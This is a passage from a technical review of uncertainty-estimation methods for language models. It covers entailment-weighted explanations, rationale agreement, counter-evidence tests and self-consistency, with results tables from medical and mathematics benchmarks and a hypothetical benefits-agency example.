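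None of these correlations shows whether the score can find wrong verdicts, since a model can depend faithfully on a false step. For example, the prompt that Da and colleagues used includes the question of which season it is in Canada when it is summer in Australia. The sample reasoning correctly states that the countries are in opposite hemispheres and that opposite hemispheres have opposite seasons, but concludes, "It is summer in Canada." A graph with the correct ending would differ in a single edge, and the embeddings of "summer" and "winter" sentences are probably close, so the distance between the right and wrong reasoning would be small.

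The graph also comes from separate prompts rather than from the rationale that accompanied the verdict, so it shows how the model organises the problem when asked to. Its clearest advantage is that a human reader can see which step differs. Da and colleagues also use it to count redundant nodes, which lie on no path from the question to the result, and find them most common in GPT-4o-mini.

### Sample size and cost

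Comparing every pair of rationales takes $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 10 for five rationales and 190 for twenty. Entailment takes twice as many because each pair is checked in both directions. Sorting the rationales with a judge takes one extra call to a language model, though a long one.

Generating the rationales usually takes more computation than comparing them. Wawer and Chudziak needed five generations, five embeddings and ten comparisons per post, or 5,000 generations for 1,000 posts, and the embeddings and comparisons took little computation beside that. For Wang, Wang and Yang, entailment scoring took minutes for a whole dataset on one graphics processor, while sampling the answers took about 72 seconds per question. The simpler measures therefore add little computation to a system that already samples explanations with its verdicts, but a system that samples only labels would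 have to start generating several paragraphs per case. Graph-based measures add more, because building each graph takes a series of prompts. Da and colleagues, who found no standard sample size in the literature, used ten explanations per question, which means 45 graph comparisons.

Small samples also make the scores coarse. When a judge sorts three rationales into groups, the entropy can only be 0, 0.64 or 1.10. With five rationales there are seven possible values, and with eight at most 22. Scores averaged over pairs look finer, but the pairs are not independent, and one odd rationale among eight changes seven of the 28 comparisons. Small samples can also miss rare grounds. A ground the model gives one time in ten will be absent from 59% of batches of five, 43% of batches of eight and 12% of batches of twenty.

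## Weighting verdicts by how well their explanations hold up

The measures described so far compare the sampled rationales with one another. A system can instead check each rationale against the case and give more weight to those that hold up, which yields one confidence figure for the verdict. Three works from 2023 and 2024 developed this idea, testing it on models that their developers have since replaced.

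### Cycles of Thought

Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, reason that people trust an answer when a plausible explanation exists for it and no other answer has one. Their method handles multiple-choice questions in four steps:

1. The model writes $N$ explanations of the question, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Each ends in an answer, which the system discards.
2. The model reads the question together with one explanation and judges whether the question entails it. The probability it gives to "yes" is the explanation's weight, $\rho_n$.
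3. The model reads the question and the explanation again, and the system records the probability it now gives to each answer option.
4. The system averages these probabilities over the explanations, using the weights.

In symbols, the confidence in answer $a$ to question $q$ is

$$\hat p(a\mid q)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\rho_n}{z}\;p(a\mid q,e_n),\qquad z=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

where $e_n$ is explanation $n$ and $p(a\mid q,e_n)$ is the probability from step 3. The model doesn't write explanations to order for each option, so an option gains support only if some of the sampled explanations lead to it.

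Suppose that the benefits agency samples four explanations for a man's claim. All the probabilities here are invented.

| Explanation | Weight $\rho_n$ | Probability of "refuse" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| His savings exceed the limit | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| He has lived in the country too short a time | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.540 |
| His medical certificate has expired | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| He meets every condition | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
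| Total | 2.0 | | 1.655 |

The confidence in refusing is 1.655/2.0, or 0.83, which leaves 0.17 for granting. A plain vote gives 3/4, or 0.75. Averaging the four probabilities with equal weights gives 0.69, because two of the refusals were made with lower confidence. Weighting the votes without using the probabilities from step 3 gives 1.8/2.0, or 0.90.

With five explanations, the method needs fifteen model calls, compared with five for a vote, although ten of the fifteen return little more than a single token. It also needs token probabilities.

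Becker and Soatto tested it on two OpenAI models from November 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. The questions came from five multiple-choice sets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MedQA (medical exams), and the law and physics parts of MMLU, a broad exam collection. They used up to 250 questions per set for GPT-3.5 and 100 for GPT-4. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five sets.

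| Confidence score | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.671 |
| Stated probabilities for the five best guesses | 0.619 | 0.731 |
| Token probabilities, no explanation | 0.742 | 0.797 |
| Vote share among five step-by-step samples | 0.789 | 0.801 |
| Weighted explanations, simple prompt | 0.800 | 0.859 |
| Weighted explanations, step-by-step prompt | 0.802 | 0.852 |

The gain in AUROC over a vote is about 0.01 for GPT-3.5 and 0.05 to 0.06 for GPT-4. GPT-4's gains came almost entirely from CommonsenseQA (0.73 to 0.88 with the simple prompt) and TruthfulQA (0.79 to 0.95). Both sets have much shorter questions than law and medicine, which doesn't fit Becker and Soatto's explanation that the gains come mainly from complex questions such as those in law. On each of the other three sets, one version of the method beat the vote and the other lost to it. The samples are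 also small. GPT-4 got 92% of the physics questions right, so an AUROC on 100 of them depends on about eight wrong answers.

Weighting did not improve calibration. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence, was 0.15 for the vote with GPT-3.5 and 0.18 to 0.19 for the weighted method. With GPT-4, both methods had an error of about 0.14. Becker and Soatto consider this a minor problem because calibration can be judged only if future questions resemble the test questions, which nobody can verify. But an agency that picks its cut-off on a calibration set has to make the same assumption, so it can't dismiss the problem as easily.

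### What the weights add to a vote

The method changes a plain vote by replacing each vote with a set of probabilities and weighting each explanation by the entailment judgement. Becker and Soatto tested the two changes separately with GPT-3.5 and found that the weights had little effect on AUROC.

| Question set | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Probabilities, equal weights | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
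| CommonsenseQA | 0.763 | 0.708 | 0.783 | 0.779 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.805 | 0.818 | 0.859 | 0.853 |
| MedQA | 0.781 | 0.762 | 0.778 | 0.798 |
| MMLU law | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.774 | 0.792 |
| MMLU physics | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Average | 0.789 | 0.767 | 0.805 | 0.811 |

Weighting the votes by entailment made them worse on four of the five datasets. Averaging the probabilities with equal weights did better than the vote, and adding entailment weights raised the average AUROC by only another 0.006. Even that overstates the gain, because the full method's law score matches the step-by-step version in the main results, while its other four scores match the simple version, which scored 0.736 on law. Without law, the averages are 0.813 with equal weights and 0.816 with entailment weights. An AUROC of 0.8 measured on 250 questions has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the difference could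 easily be chance.

Most of the small gain therefore seems to come from replacing votes with probabilities. This makes sense because many questions get the same score when there are only five votes, whereas averaged probabilities rarely tie. Probabilities can also distinguish between unanimous verdicts. If five explanations all lead to "refuse" with a probability of 0.99, the case scores higher than if the probability were 0.60, although both votes are 5–0. Becker and Soatto ran this breakdown only for GPT-3.5, so it doesn't show where the larger gain for GPT-4 came from.

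The formula also limits the effect of the weights when the verdict is unanimous, because a weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest terms. If every explanation leads to "refuse" with a probability of at least 0.95, the final confidence is at least 0.95 whatever the weights. The refusal of the woman's claim, which the model gave eight times on four grounds, would probably get a very high score. The method does not penalize variety among the grounds. In this respect it is closer to the view of Wang and colleagues, who found agreement reached by different routes reassuring, than to the proposal.

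The entailment judgement is still useful in her case because it shows whether her file supports each ground. If she fails all four conditions, the file entails every ground and the variety is harmless. If the file supports none of them, all eight weights should be low, and a caseworker ought to see the claim. But dividing by $z$ removes this information, so eight weights of 0.05 give the same confidence as eight weights of 0.95. Since $z$ is already computed, an agency could keep the average weight, $z/N$, as a separate warning, though Becker and Soatto did not test it as one.

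### When the model endorses a bad explanation

The same model writes and judges the explanations, so it can repeat a mistake from one step in the other. In the man's case, suppose the fourth explanation is correct and he does meet every condition. The model gave that explanation a weight of only 0.2 and the false claim about his savings a weight of 0.9, so the weighting raised its confidence in the wrong verdict from 0.69 to 0.83. If a better judge had reversed the order of the weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9), the confidence in refusing would have been 0.515, which is close enough to an even split that most cut-offs would send the claim to a caseworker.

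So the weighting helps only if the model tends to endorse correct explanations more strongly than incorrect ones. If it endorses them all equally, the result is the same as the equal-weight average.

Becker and Soatto looked for such a tendency on TruthfulQA by telling GPT-3.5 which answer to justify, sometimes the right one and sometimes a wrong one, and comparing the explanations. The probability of the text barely distinguished them, so the model was almost as likely to generate a justification for a wrong answer as for the right one. The entailment probabilities separated them better, because a distinct group of the explanations for wrong answers had low values. The system can therefore discount some bad explanations, but Becker and Soatto acknowledge that the entailment judgement still fails on others.

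The test is also easier than the real task. When a model is told to explain a wrong answer, the explanation may be visibly strained, but a model that has misread a file writes an explanation consistent with its misreading and may well judge it sound afterwards. In the police logs that Relins and Birks studied, the model took one instance of drug use as evidence of long-term abuse. If asked whether the log entailed "this person has a substance misuse problem", it would probably apply the same loose standard and agree.

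The wording of the judgement matters too. Becker and Soatto tried asking whether an explanation was the most likely one, and whether it completely described the question. On MMLU questions, neither wording distinguished explanations of right answers from explanations of wrong ones. A separate judging model might help by making different mistakes from the model that wrote the explanations, but their experiments did not include one.

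### Stated confidence in an explanation and its stability

Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, had earlier compared two ways of judging whether an explanation is reliable. In the first, they asked OpenAI models to solve a problem step by step and give a confidence percentage for each step and for the final answer. The percentages were almost always 100, and averaged 94.46% over five datasets and two types of explanation, so they were little help in telling good explanations from bad.

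The other way was to vary the question or the sampling and measure how much the explanation changed. The model answered either ten paraphrases of the question or the original question five times at a temperature of 1.0. The score was the average agreement between the new explanations and the original, measured with Chain-of-Thought Agreement, a step-matching measure that Tanneru and colleagues introduced in this work. They used 100 questions from each of five datasets: three of school mathematics problems, one of yes/no questions on general knowledge, and one of yes/no questions on whether statements about sport are plausible.

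They report that correct answers had more stable explanations than wrong ones, but their significance tests support this much more weakly than that summary suggests. For each dataset and each way of disturbing the model, they tested whether average stability differed between right and wrong answers.

| Model | Datasets | Tests | Significant at the 5% level | Wrong answers had the more stable explanations |
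|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | mathematics | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | yes/no questions | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| InstructGPT | mathematics | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| InstructGPT | yes/no questions | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The effect is clear only for the older model, InstructGPT, on mathematics. With 100 questions per test, a modest effect could easily go undetected, so the lack of a clear effect for GPT-3.5 doesn't show that stability is useless. But the yes/no questions are the closest to a benefits decision, and on those the difference was in the wrong direction in five of eight tests.

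The comparison also mixes differences in reasoning with disagreement over the answer. The study kept all the new explanations, including those that ended in a different answer. Such explanations usually differ in at least one step, so part of the instability is just the split in the verdicts. Tanneru and colleagues did not compare stability with a vote or look only at unanimous verdicts, so they did not show that the rationales add information beyond the verdicts.

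They also report that more stable explanations were more faithful, meaning the model's answer depended more on the stated steps. For step-by-step explanations, the evidence is a comparison of averages across five datasets, all with InstructGPT, and one dataset did not fit the pattern.

### Explaining before answering

Sampled explanations might also help indirectly, by making the votes more informative. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, tested this on eight models and nine datasets of mathematics, general reasoning, planning and family relationships. They sampled 40 answers per question at a temperature of 0.4 and computed three confidence scores from the votes: the majority's share, their entropy rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the gap between the two most common answers. They compared a prompt that asked for the answer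 alone with four that asked for reasoning first, in plain language, as sub-questions, as a computer program, or as a mixture of these.

*Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* mainly used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. All four kinds of reasoning significantly improved the score for every model except LLaMA-7B, the smallest of Meta's models in the test. The 2025 version of the paper limits this claim to large models.

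This result is hard to interpret because reasoning first also made the answers more accurate, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. If a model always reports a confidence equal to its overall accuracy $A$, its Brier score is $A(1-A)$, even though a constant confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Plain-language reasoning raised the accuracy of LLaMA-70B from 58% to 82%, averaged over the datasets. For a constant confidence, that alone would lower the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.15. For LLaMA-7B, accuracy rose from 40% to 56%, which would leave the score at 0.24 to 0.25. LLaMA-7B, the one model that did not benefit, is thus the one whose higher accuracy would not have lowered the score. This comparison is rough because the accuracies are averages over very different datasets. Lyu and colleagues found a similar trend in expected calibration error, which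 suggests that some of the improvement was real, but neither measure shows whether the votes gave lower confidence to wrong answers than to right ones.

Becker and Soatto's method ranked answers less accurately when GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations after the answer instead of before it. The AUROC fell on all five question sets, from an average of 0.80 to 0.77, and the calibration error rose from 0.19 to 0.25. An explanation written afterwards can only justify an answer the model has already chosen, which gives the benefits agency a reason to ask for the ground before the verdict.

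The vote measures generally did better than stated confidence. For GPT-4, the three vote measures had average Brier scores of 0.114 to 0.119, against 0.154 for confidence stated in words and 0.181 for confidence stated as a percentage. However, confidence stated in words did better than all three vote measures on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several facts. It scored 0.329 for GPT-3.5 and 0.195 for GPT-4, against 0.376 and 0.205 for the best vote measure. On the yes/no questions about sport, the vote measures did clearly better.

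Lyu and colleagues used 40 samples, but most of the improvement came with the first three to five, and the scores levelled off at 15 to 20. They discarded the reasoning after extracting the answers, which they list as a limitation. Their results therefore concern the effect of reasoning on the votes, and don't test whether differences in the reasoning itself predict errors.

### Newer models

Researchers still use these ideas. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) groups Chain-of-Thought Agreement and the comparison of reasoning graphs as explanation-based methods. The main change since 2024 is that many models now produce long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that the confidence these models state is consistently better calibrated than that of counterparts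 not trained to reason this way, because they adjust it as they reason. However, Mei and colleagues (2025), cited in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), found that reasoning models are typically overconfident, and more so with deeper reasoning. The two findings are compatible, since a model can be overconfident and still better calibrated than its counterpart.

Overconfidence after long reasoning would be a particular problem for the method in *Cycles of Thought*. Once a model has read a long argument for refusing a claim, it may give "refuse" a probability of nearly 1, whether or not the argument is sound. If every explanation has this effect, the probabilities from step 3 effectively become votes, and the method reduces to the entailment-weighted vote, which, with GPT-3.5, did worse than a plain vote.

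## Unanimous verdicts with different reasons in medical questions

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang tested whether differences among the reasons can reveal that a unanimous verdict is wrong. They compared right and wrong verdicts on RSE, their measure of how strongly the concluding claims of the rationales entail one another.

The study used an existing system for multiple-choice medical questions. In the first round, the model answers a question eight times at a temperature of 0.7 and writes a rationale each time. If all eight verdicts match, the system stops. Otherwise the model writes search queries about the points in dispute, the system retrieves medical documents, and the model answers eight more times with those documents and its earlier answers in the prompt. This repeats until the vote is unanimous or eight rounds have passed. The study used Qwen3-8B as its main model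 and repeated part of the work with Llama-3.1-8B and with HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model trained for medical reasoning. All three have about 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

The final vote in this process is almost useless for detecting errors, because the system keeps going until the samples agree, and in later rounds the model is prompted to answer "towards lower entropy". On MedQA exam questions, the final vote had an AUROC of 0.512 for finding wrong answers, while the entropy of the first-round vote had 0.681. The first-round vote is more useful because the model has not yet read its own earlier answers.

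### How often unanimous verdicts are wrong

The table gives the share of questions on which Qwen3-8B was unanimous in the first round, and the share of those unanimous verdicts that were wrong. MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA are also collections of exam questions, and MedXpertQA contains expert-level questions on which the system does little better than guessing.

| Question set | Unanimous in the first round | Wrong among the unanimous |
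|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, 100 of the 746 unanimous verdicts (13.4%) were wrong. Unanimity is still informative there, since the error rate was 58.2% on questions where the samples took four rounds to agree. On MedXpertQA, about four in five unanimous verdicts were wrong. Error rates varied by specialty, from 10.8% in neurology to 26.2% in emergency medicine, but these rates are based on only 4 and 11 errors. HuatuoGPT did better on MedQA, where 6.2% of its unanimous verdicts were wrong.

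*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such mistakes self-consistent errors, and counts a wrong answer as one only if 15 random samples and the model's most likely answer all have the same meaning. These errors can do harm. Wang, Wang and Yang cite a randomised trial in which physicians who saw wrong suggestions from a language model were 14 percentage points less accurate in their diagnoses, despite earlier training in AI literacy.

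### Whether a shared mistake has a shared reason

Wang, Wang and Yang assume that if the model knows the answer, all eight rationales should cite the same mechanism, such as the way an antibody works. If the verdict comes from an error the model picked up in training, they expect the rationales to diverge, because there is no true mechanism to cite and the model makes up a different justification for each sample.

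But a model that has learned a wrong rule can also apply it in all eight samples and give the same mechanism as its explanation each time. The rationales would then agree, and anyone relying on RSE would trust the verdict.

In one of the two cases described in detail, a patient who has spent a week in hospital after a stroke develops a fever, a cough and a new shadow on the lung. All eight samples give *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause, and all eight rationales rely on its being a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital. None takes into account the week in hospital, which points to the correct answer, *Staphylococcus aureus*. One rationale carefully rules out two other infections before reaching the wrong conclusion. In the other case, all eight samples correctly explain what a type of antibody does, citing the same mechanism. Because the rationales agree in both cases, a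 measure of rationale divergence would probably not distinguish the right verdict from the wrong one.

Each account plausibly explains some errors. RSE would separate wrong unanimous verdicts from right ones well if most of the wrong ones came with differing reasons, but its AUROC would be close to 0.5 or lower if most came with a single shared reason.

### The signals compared within unanimous cases

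The result is much closer to 0.5 than to 1. The table gives the AUROC of each signal on the 746 unanimous MedQA questions. The counter-evidence test gives the model documents that might contradict its verdict and checks whether the verdict changes.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Verdict entropy or vote share | 0.500 |
| Rationale agreement (RSE) | 0.587 |
| Stated confidence | 0.599 |
| P(True) | 0.602 |
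| Counter-evidence test | 0.642 |
| Sequence log-probability | 0.680 |
| Counter-evidence test and RSE | 0.685 |
| Counter-evidence test, RSE and log-probability | 0.730 |

Rationale agreement alone does not predict errors better than stated confidence here. With only 100 wrong verdicts, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03, so RSE, stated confidence and P(True) perform about equally well. RSE does better than chance, so wrong verdicts tend to come with more varied reasons, but only weakly.

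An AUROC of 0.587 would help a reviewer only a little, according to a rough calculation that assumes the scores of right and wrong verdicts follow bell curves of equal width. A clinician who reviewed the fifth of the unanimous verdicts whose rationales agree least would find about 28 of the 100 errors, compared with 20 in a random fifth. The error rate among the unreviewed verdicts would fall from 13.4% to about 12%. With the best combination in the table, the clinician would find about 45 errors, and the rate would fall to about 9%.

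Sequence log-probability, the strongest single signal, is the average logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Higher values went with correct answers only within the unanimous cases. On all MedQA questions, including contested ones, its AUROC was 0.400 for Qwen3-8B and 0.205 for Llama, so wrong answers tended to have higher probabilities. Anyone using it would have to restrict it to unanimous cases and check its direction on a calibration set. It also requires access to token probabilities.

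### What rationales add to the other signals

RSE is more useful when combined with the counter-evidence test. Adding it raised the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.685, so the two signals detect partly different errors.

A second experiment covered all the questions, unanimous or not. Wang, Wang and Yang computed 34 features in five families, which describe the votes, their entropy, persistent minorities, the rationales and the retrieved documents. They combined the features by logistic regression, which gives each one a weight, and then left out one family at a time. The abstract compares the score from all 34 features on MedQA, 0.696, with the final vote's 0.512, but the entropy of the first-round vote is a fairer baseline.

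| Question set | First-round verdict entropy | All features | Without rationale features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.681 | 0.696 | 0.682 |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 0.703 | 0.704 | 0.674 |
| MedMCQA | 0.641 | 0.659 | 0.645 |

Without the rationale features, the elaborate score does about as well as counting the first eight verdicts, or worse. With them, its AUROC is higher by 0.015 and 0.018 on two sets and ties on the third. Removing any other group of features changed the AUROC by at most 0.01 and often raised it. Those other features mostly reflect how hard the question is. Their correlations with stand-ins for difficulty, such as the number of rounds, were at least 0.93, while those of the rationale features were at most 0.39. Rationales therefore contain information that the votes lack, but the gain is small. It might be larger for weaker models. With Llama on MedQA, the full score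 reached 0.825 against 0.790 for verdict entropy, but the experiment that removes the rationale features covers only Qwen3-8B.

### Challenging a unanimous verdict

The counter-evidence test reverses the system's usual search by looking for evidence against the unanimous verdict, and doesn't compare rationales. Acting as a sceptical expert, the model writes two to four queries for such evidence, such as known exceptions or support for another option. The system retrieves up to eight documents, and the model answers the question eight more times with the documents in the prompt. The prompt also states that a devil's advocate has questioned the verdict, and instructs the model to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it. The score, called the keep rate, is the share of the eight new answers that match the original verdict.

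In the pneumonia case, one query asked about common causes of hospital-acquired pneumonia in stroke patients. Given the retrieved documents, the model switched to *Staphylococcus aureus* in all eight new answers. The documents contained nothing unusual, but the search had brought back the detail that all eight earlier rationales had ignored. So the test can find an error even when the rationales agree.

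A verdict flips when the majority of the new answers no longer supports it. Across the three main question sets, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous verdicts flipped, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. Models often change their answers when questioned, so Wang, Wang and Yang ran three control versions on the MedQA questions to check what caused the flips.

| Version | Wrong verdicts that flipped | Right verdicts that flipped |
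|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate and counter-evidence | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Devil's advocate, no documents | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Devil's advocate, unrelated documents | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Neutral instruction and counter-evidence | 12.0% | 3.6% |

The instruction alone changed no verdict, and the documents worked nearly as well without it, so the flips come from what the documents contain. The gap between wrong and right verdicts was larger with counter-evidence than with no documents, but the size of this difference is less certain, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 16.8 percentage points.

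In the first row of the table, about 14 of the 100 wrong verdicts and 27 of the 646 right ones flipped. A system that adopted the new answer would lose 27 correct answers and gain at most 14. A flip is more useful as a reason to call a clinician, because about a third of the flipped verdicts were wrong, compared with 13.4% of all unanimous ones. But this would miss the 86 wrong verdicts that did not flip when challenged.

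How reliably a flip signals an error depends on the model. Llama abandoned wrong verdicts 54.2% of the time, but it also abandoned up to 28.3% of its right ones. The test is slow, with a median of 114 seconds per question, longer than the original answers took. A benefits agency could adapt it by having the model search the file for evidence that the applicant meets each condition. But nobody has shown that the test works outside medical exams, and Wang, Wang and Yang have measured it only on multiple-choice questions, with small models and one underlying system.

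### Larger models and hospital records

Work with larger models mostly tests agreement among verdicts, but in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) also scored the reasoning. They used 551 cases from hospital records, with seven possible diagnoses. One model played the patient and another played the physician, which asked questions, ordered tests, then gave a diagnosis and explained its reasoning. They ran each case five times with GLM-4.5-Air, an openly available model with far more than 8 billion parameters, and compared the runs by embedding similarity.

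Agreement among the diagnoses had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.785 for agreement among the reasoning texts and 0.747 for the token probabilities of the diagnosis. The reasoning score is well above 0.587, but, as in the tests by Tanneru and colleagues, it includes cases where the verdict changed between runs, so it partly reflects verdict disagreement. The two agreement scores had a correlation of 0.68. Zhang and colleagues did not score the reasoning separately for unanimous cases, and there were only 52 wrong diagnoses.

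Their most consistent diagnoses were far more reliable than the unanimous verdicts on MedQA. Of the 272 cases with a similarity of at least 0.90, the model misdiagnosed three, or about 1%. Such errors fell from seven with three runs per case to one with ten. But the task was easier, since the model could order test results and there were only seven diseases. On 990 published case reports from ten specialties, with Qwen-3.5, the AUROC of diagnostic agreement fell to 0.719. Among the most consistent 32% of those cases, about 10% of the diagnoses were still wrong.

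Two physicians reviewed ten of these consistent errors. In some, the benchmark's answer was a diagnosis that doctors could establish only later, so the model's answer was reasonable at the time. In others, the model settled on a familiar but wrong explanation, such as diagnosing multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in a patient whose high calcium came from overactive parathyroid glands. Zhang and colleagues describe such errors as premature closure on a coherent explanation. Ten cases is a small sample, but they fit the pneumonia example better than the premise that samples sharing an error give different reasons.

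*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 written radiology questions and measured agreement among repeated samples. When the models had no reference material, agreement averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on wrong answers that a radiologist had labelled as high-risk. These averages don't show how well agreement ranks individual cases. However, across models and conditions, each extra percentage point of accuracy was associated with 0.40 points more agreement on the wrong answers. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may therefore be nearly unanimous.

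When Wind and colleagues added an explanation that supported the right answer, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%, but agreement on the remaining high-risk errors was still 85.4%. One distracting sentence in the explanation raised that agreement to 88.3% and made high-risk errors about a third more common. Models from different developers also make the same mistakes. Without reference material, the majority vote of three large models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek was wrong on 14.5% of the questions, and all three chose the same wrong option on 7.0% of all questions.

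Other clinical results are similar. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that leading models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident when confidence was measured by agreement among their samples, and that smaller models were worse. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models found less variation between runs on real rare-disease cases than on exam questions, although one would expect the rare diseases to be harder. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten models, after producing something to a specification, would judge that it met the specification. The more consistent models reproduced more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This kind of consistency differs from agreement across repeated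 samples, and the study compares models instead of cases, so the evidence is only indirect.

Even so, verdict agreement generally ranks answers at least as well as stated confidence in medicine. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared several signals on 1,810 exam questions with ten openly available models. The entropy of ten sampled answers did best overall, although its reliability varied by specialty and type of question. The advantage is less clear for commercial models. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, put 94 quiz cases with images to four of them, 20 times each, and reported these AUROCs:

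| Model | Vote share | Stated confidence, first answer | Vote share × average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.790 | 0.532 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.740 | 0.719 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.706 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.577 | 0.597 | 0.629 |

With so few cases, each figure could be off by about 0.1 in either direction, so only the gap for Gemini is convincing. The product in the last column does better than the vote share for all four models. When a verdict is unanimous, the vote share is 1 and the product equals the average stated confidence, which can still rank cases with the same vote share.

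### Scattered reasons behind right answers

Varied reasons can work as a warning only if right answers come with reasonably stable reasons. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 MedQA questions ten times each and had them list three to five key clinical concepts with every answer. They compared the lists by Jaccard overlap, the number of concepts two lists share divided by the number of distinct concepts across the two. Two lists of five with one concept in common have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11.

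The average overlap between lists from different runs was 0.03 to 0.14, depending on the model. MedGemma, Google's medical model, was right 87% of the time and gave its usual answer in 96% of runs, but its lists had an overlap of 0.07. OpenBioLLM, the least accurate model at 55%, had an overlap of 0.03. A system that treated low overlap as a warning would send nearly every answer to a clinician, including most of the right ones.

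The choice of measure probably accounts for much of the apparent disagreement among reasons. When Bolla and colleagues compared the full reasoning texts by embedding similarity, MedGemma scored 0.84 and OpenBioLLM 0.79, which looks like close agreement for both. If the overlap score requires the same wording, "cardiac anomalies" and "overriding great vessel" count as different concepts even when they refer to the same finding. Nearly all the reasons differ under the overlap score and agree under embedding similarity, and neither measure separates the best model from the worst by much.

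Bolla and colleagues also removed each cited concept from the question and asked the model again. The verdict changed for 21.2% of the concepts cited for correct answers and 39.8% of those cited for wrong ones. They conclude that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and add the reasons afterwards. A simpler explanation is that an exam question usually contains several clues to the right answer, so the answer survives the loss of one, while a wrong answer has less support and changes more easily. That would match the counter-evidence test, in which wrong verdicts were also easier to change.

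## Different reasons for the same answer in mathematics and logic

In the medical exams, the rationales behind wrong unanimous verdicts varied only slightly more than those behind right ones. Such variety is easier to interpret in mathematics and logic, where many problems have several sound solutions and a reader can check each step. Wang and colleagues, who introduced self-consistency, trusted an answer more when the model had reached it in different ways. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) summarises their premise that a complex problem has several routes to its one correct answer, while errors lead to different answers.

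### What agreement between routes is worth

Suppose two people solve a problem by unrelated methods and each goes wrong one time in five. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. If a mistake is equally likely to lead to any of ten wrong answers, they give the same wrong answer only 0.4% of the time. Matching answers are wrong in 0.4 of every 64.4 cases, or 0.6%. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so any two wrong answers match, and matching answers are wrong in 4 of every 68 cases, or 5.9%. If the second person copies the first one's method, mistakes included, matching answers are wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single answer.

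Agreement among sampled answers is good evidence only if mistakes occur independently and wrong answers tend to differ. Different reasons suggest independence, since two solutions with no step in common can't share a faulty step. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes the opposite case, where a system checks the model's current answer several times during one chain of reasoning. The checks share most of their reasoning, so if that reasoning is wrong, they will all be wrong.

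Separately sampled solutions avoid this problem, but they still come from one model, so they can agree on a wrong answer simply because the model tends to give it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measured how much of the agreement on wrong answers would remain if the samples were fully independent. They used repeated runs on each question to estimate which wrong answers the model tends to give, then simulated independent draws with those tendencies. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of GPT-4.1's agreement on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and 59% to 78% on AIME, an American mathematics contest with numerical answers. For five openly available models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both.

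Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how much wrong answers scatter. The main experiment used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning from the same weights. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. The collision index is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical:

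$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong samples and $n_a$ is the number that give the wrong answer $a$. If four of five wrong samples agree, the index is 12/20, or 0.6.

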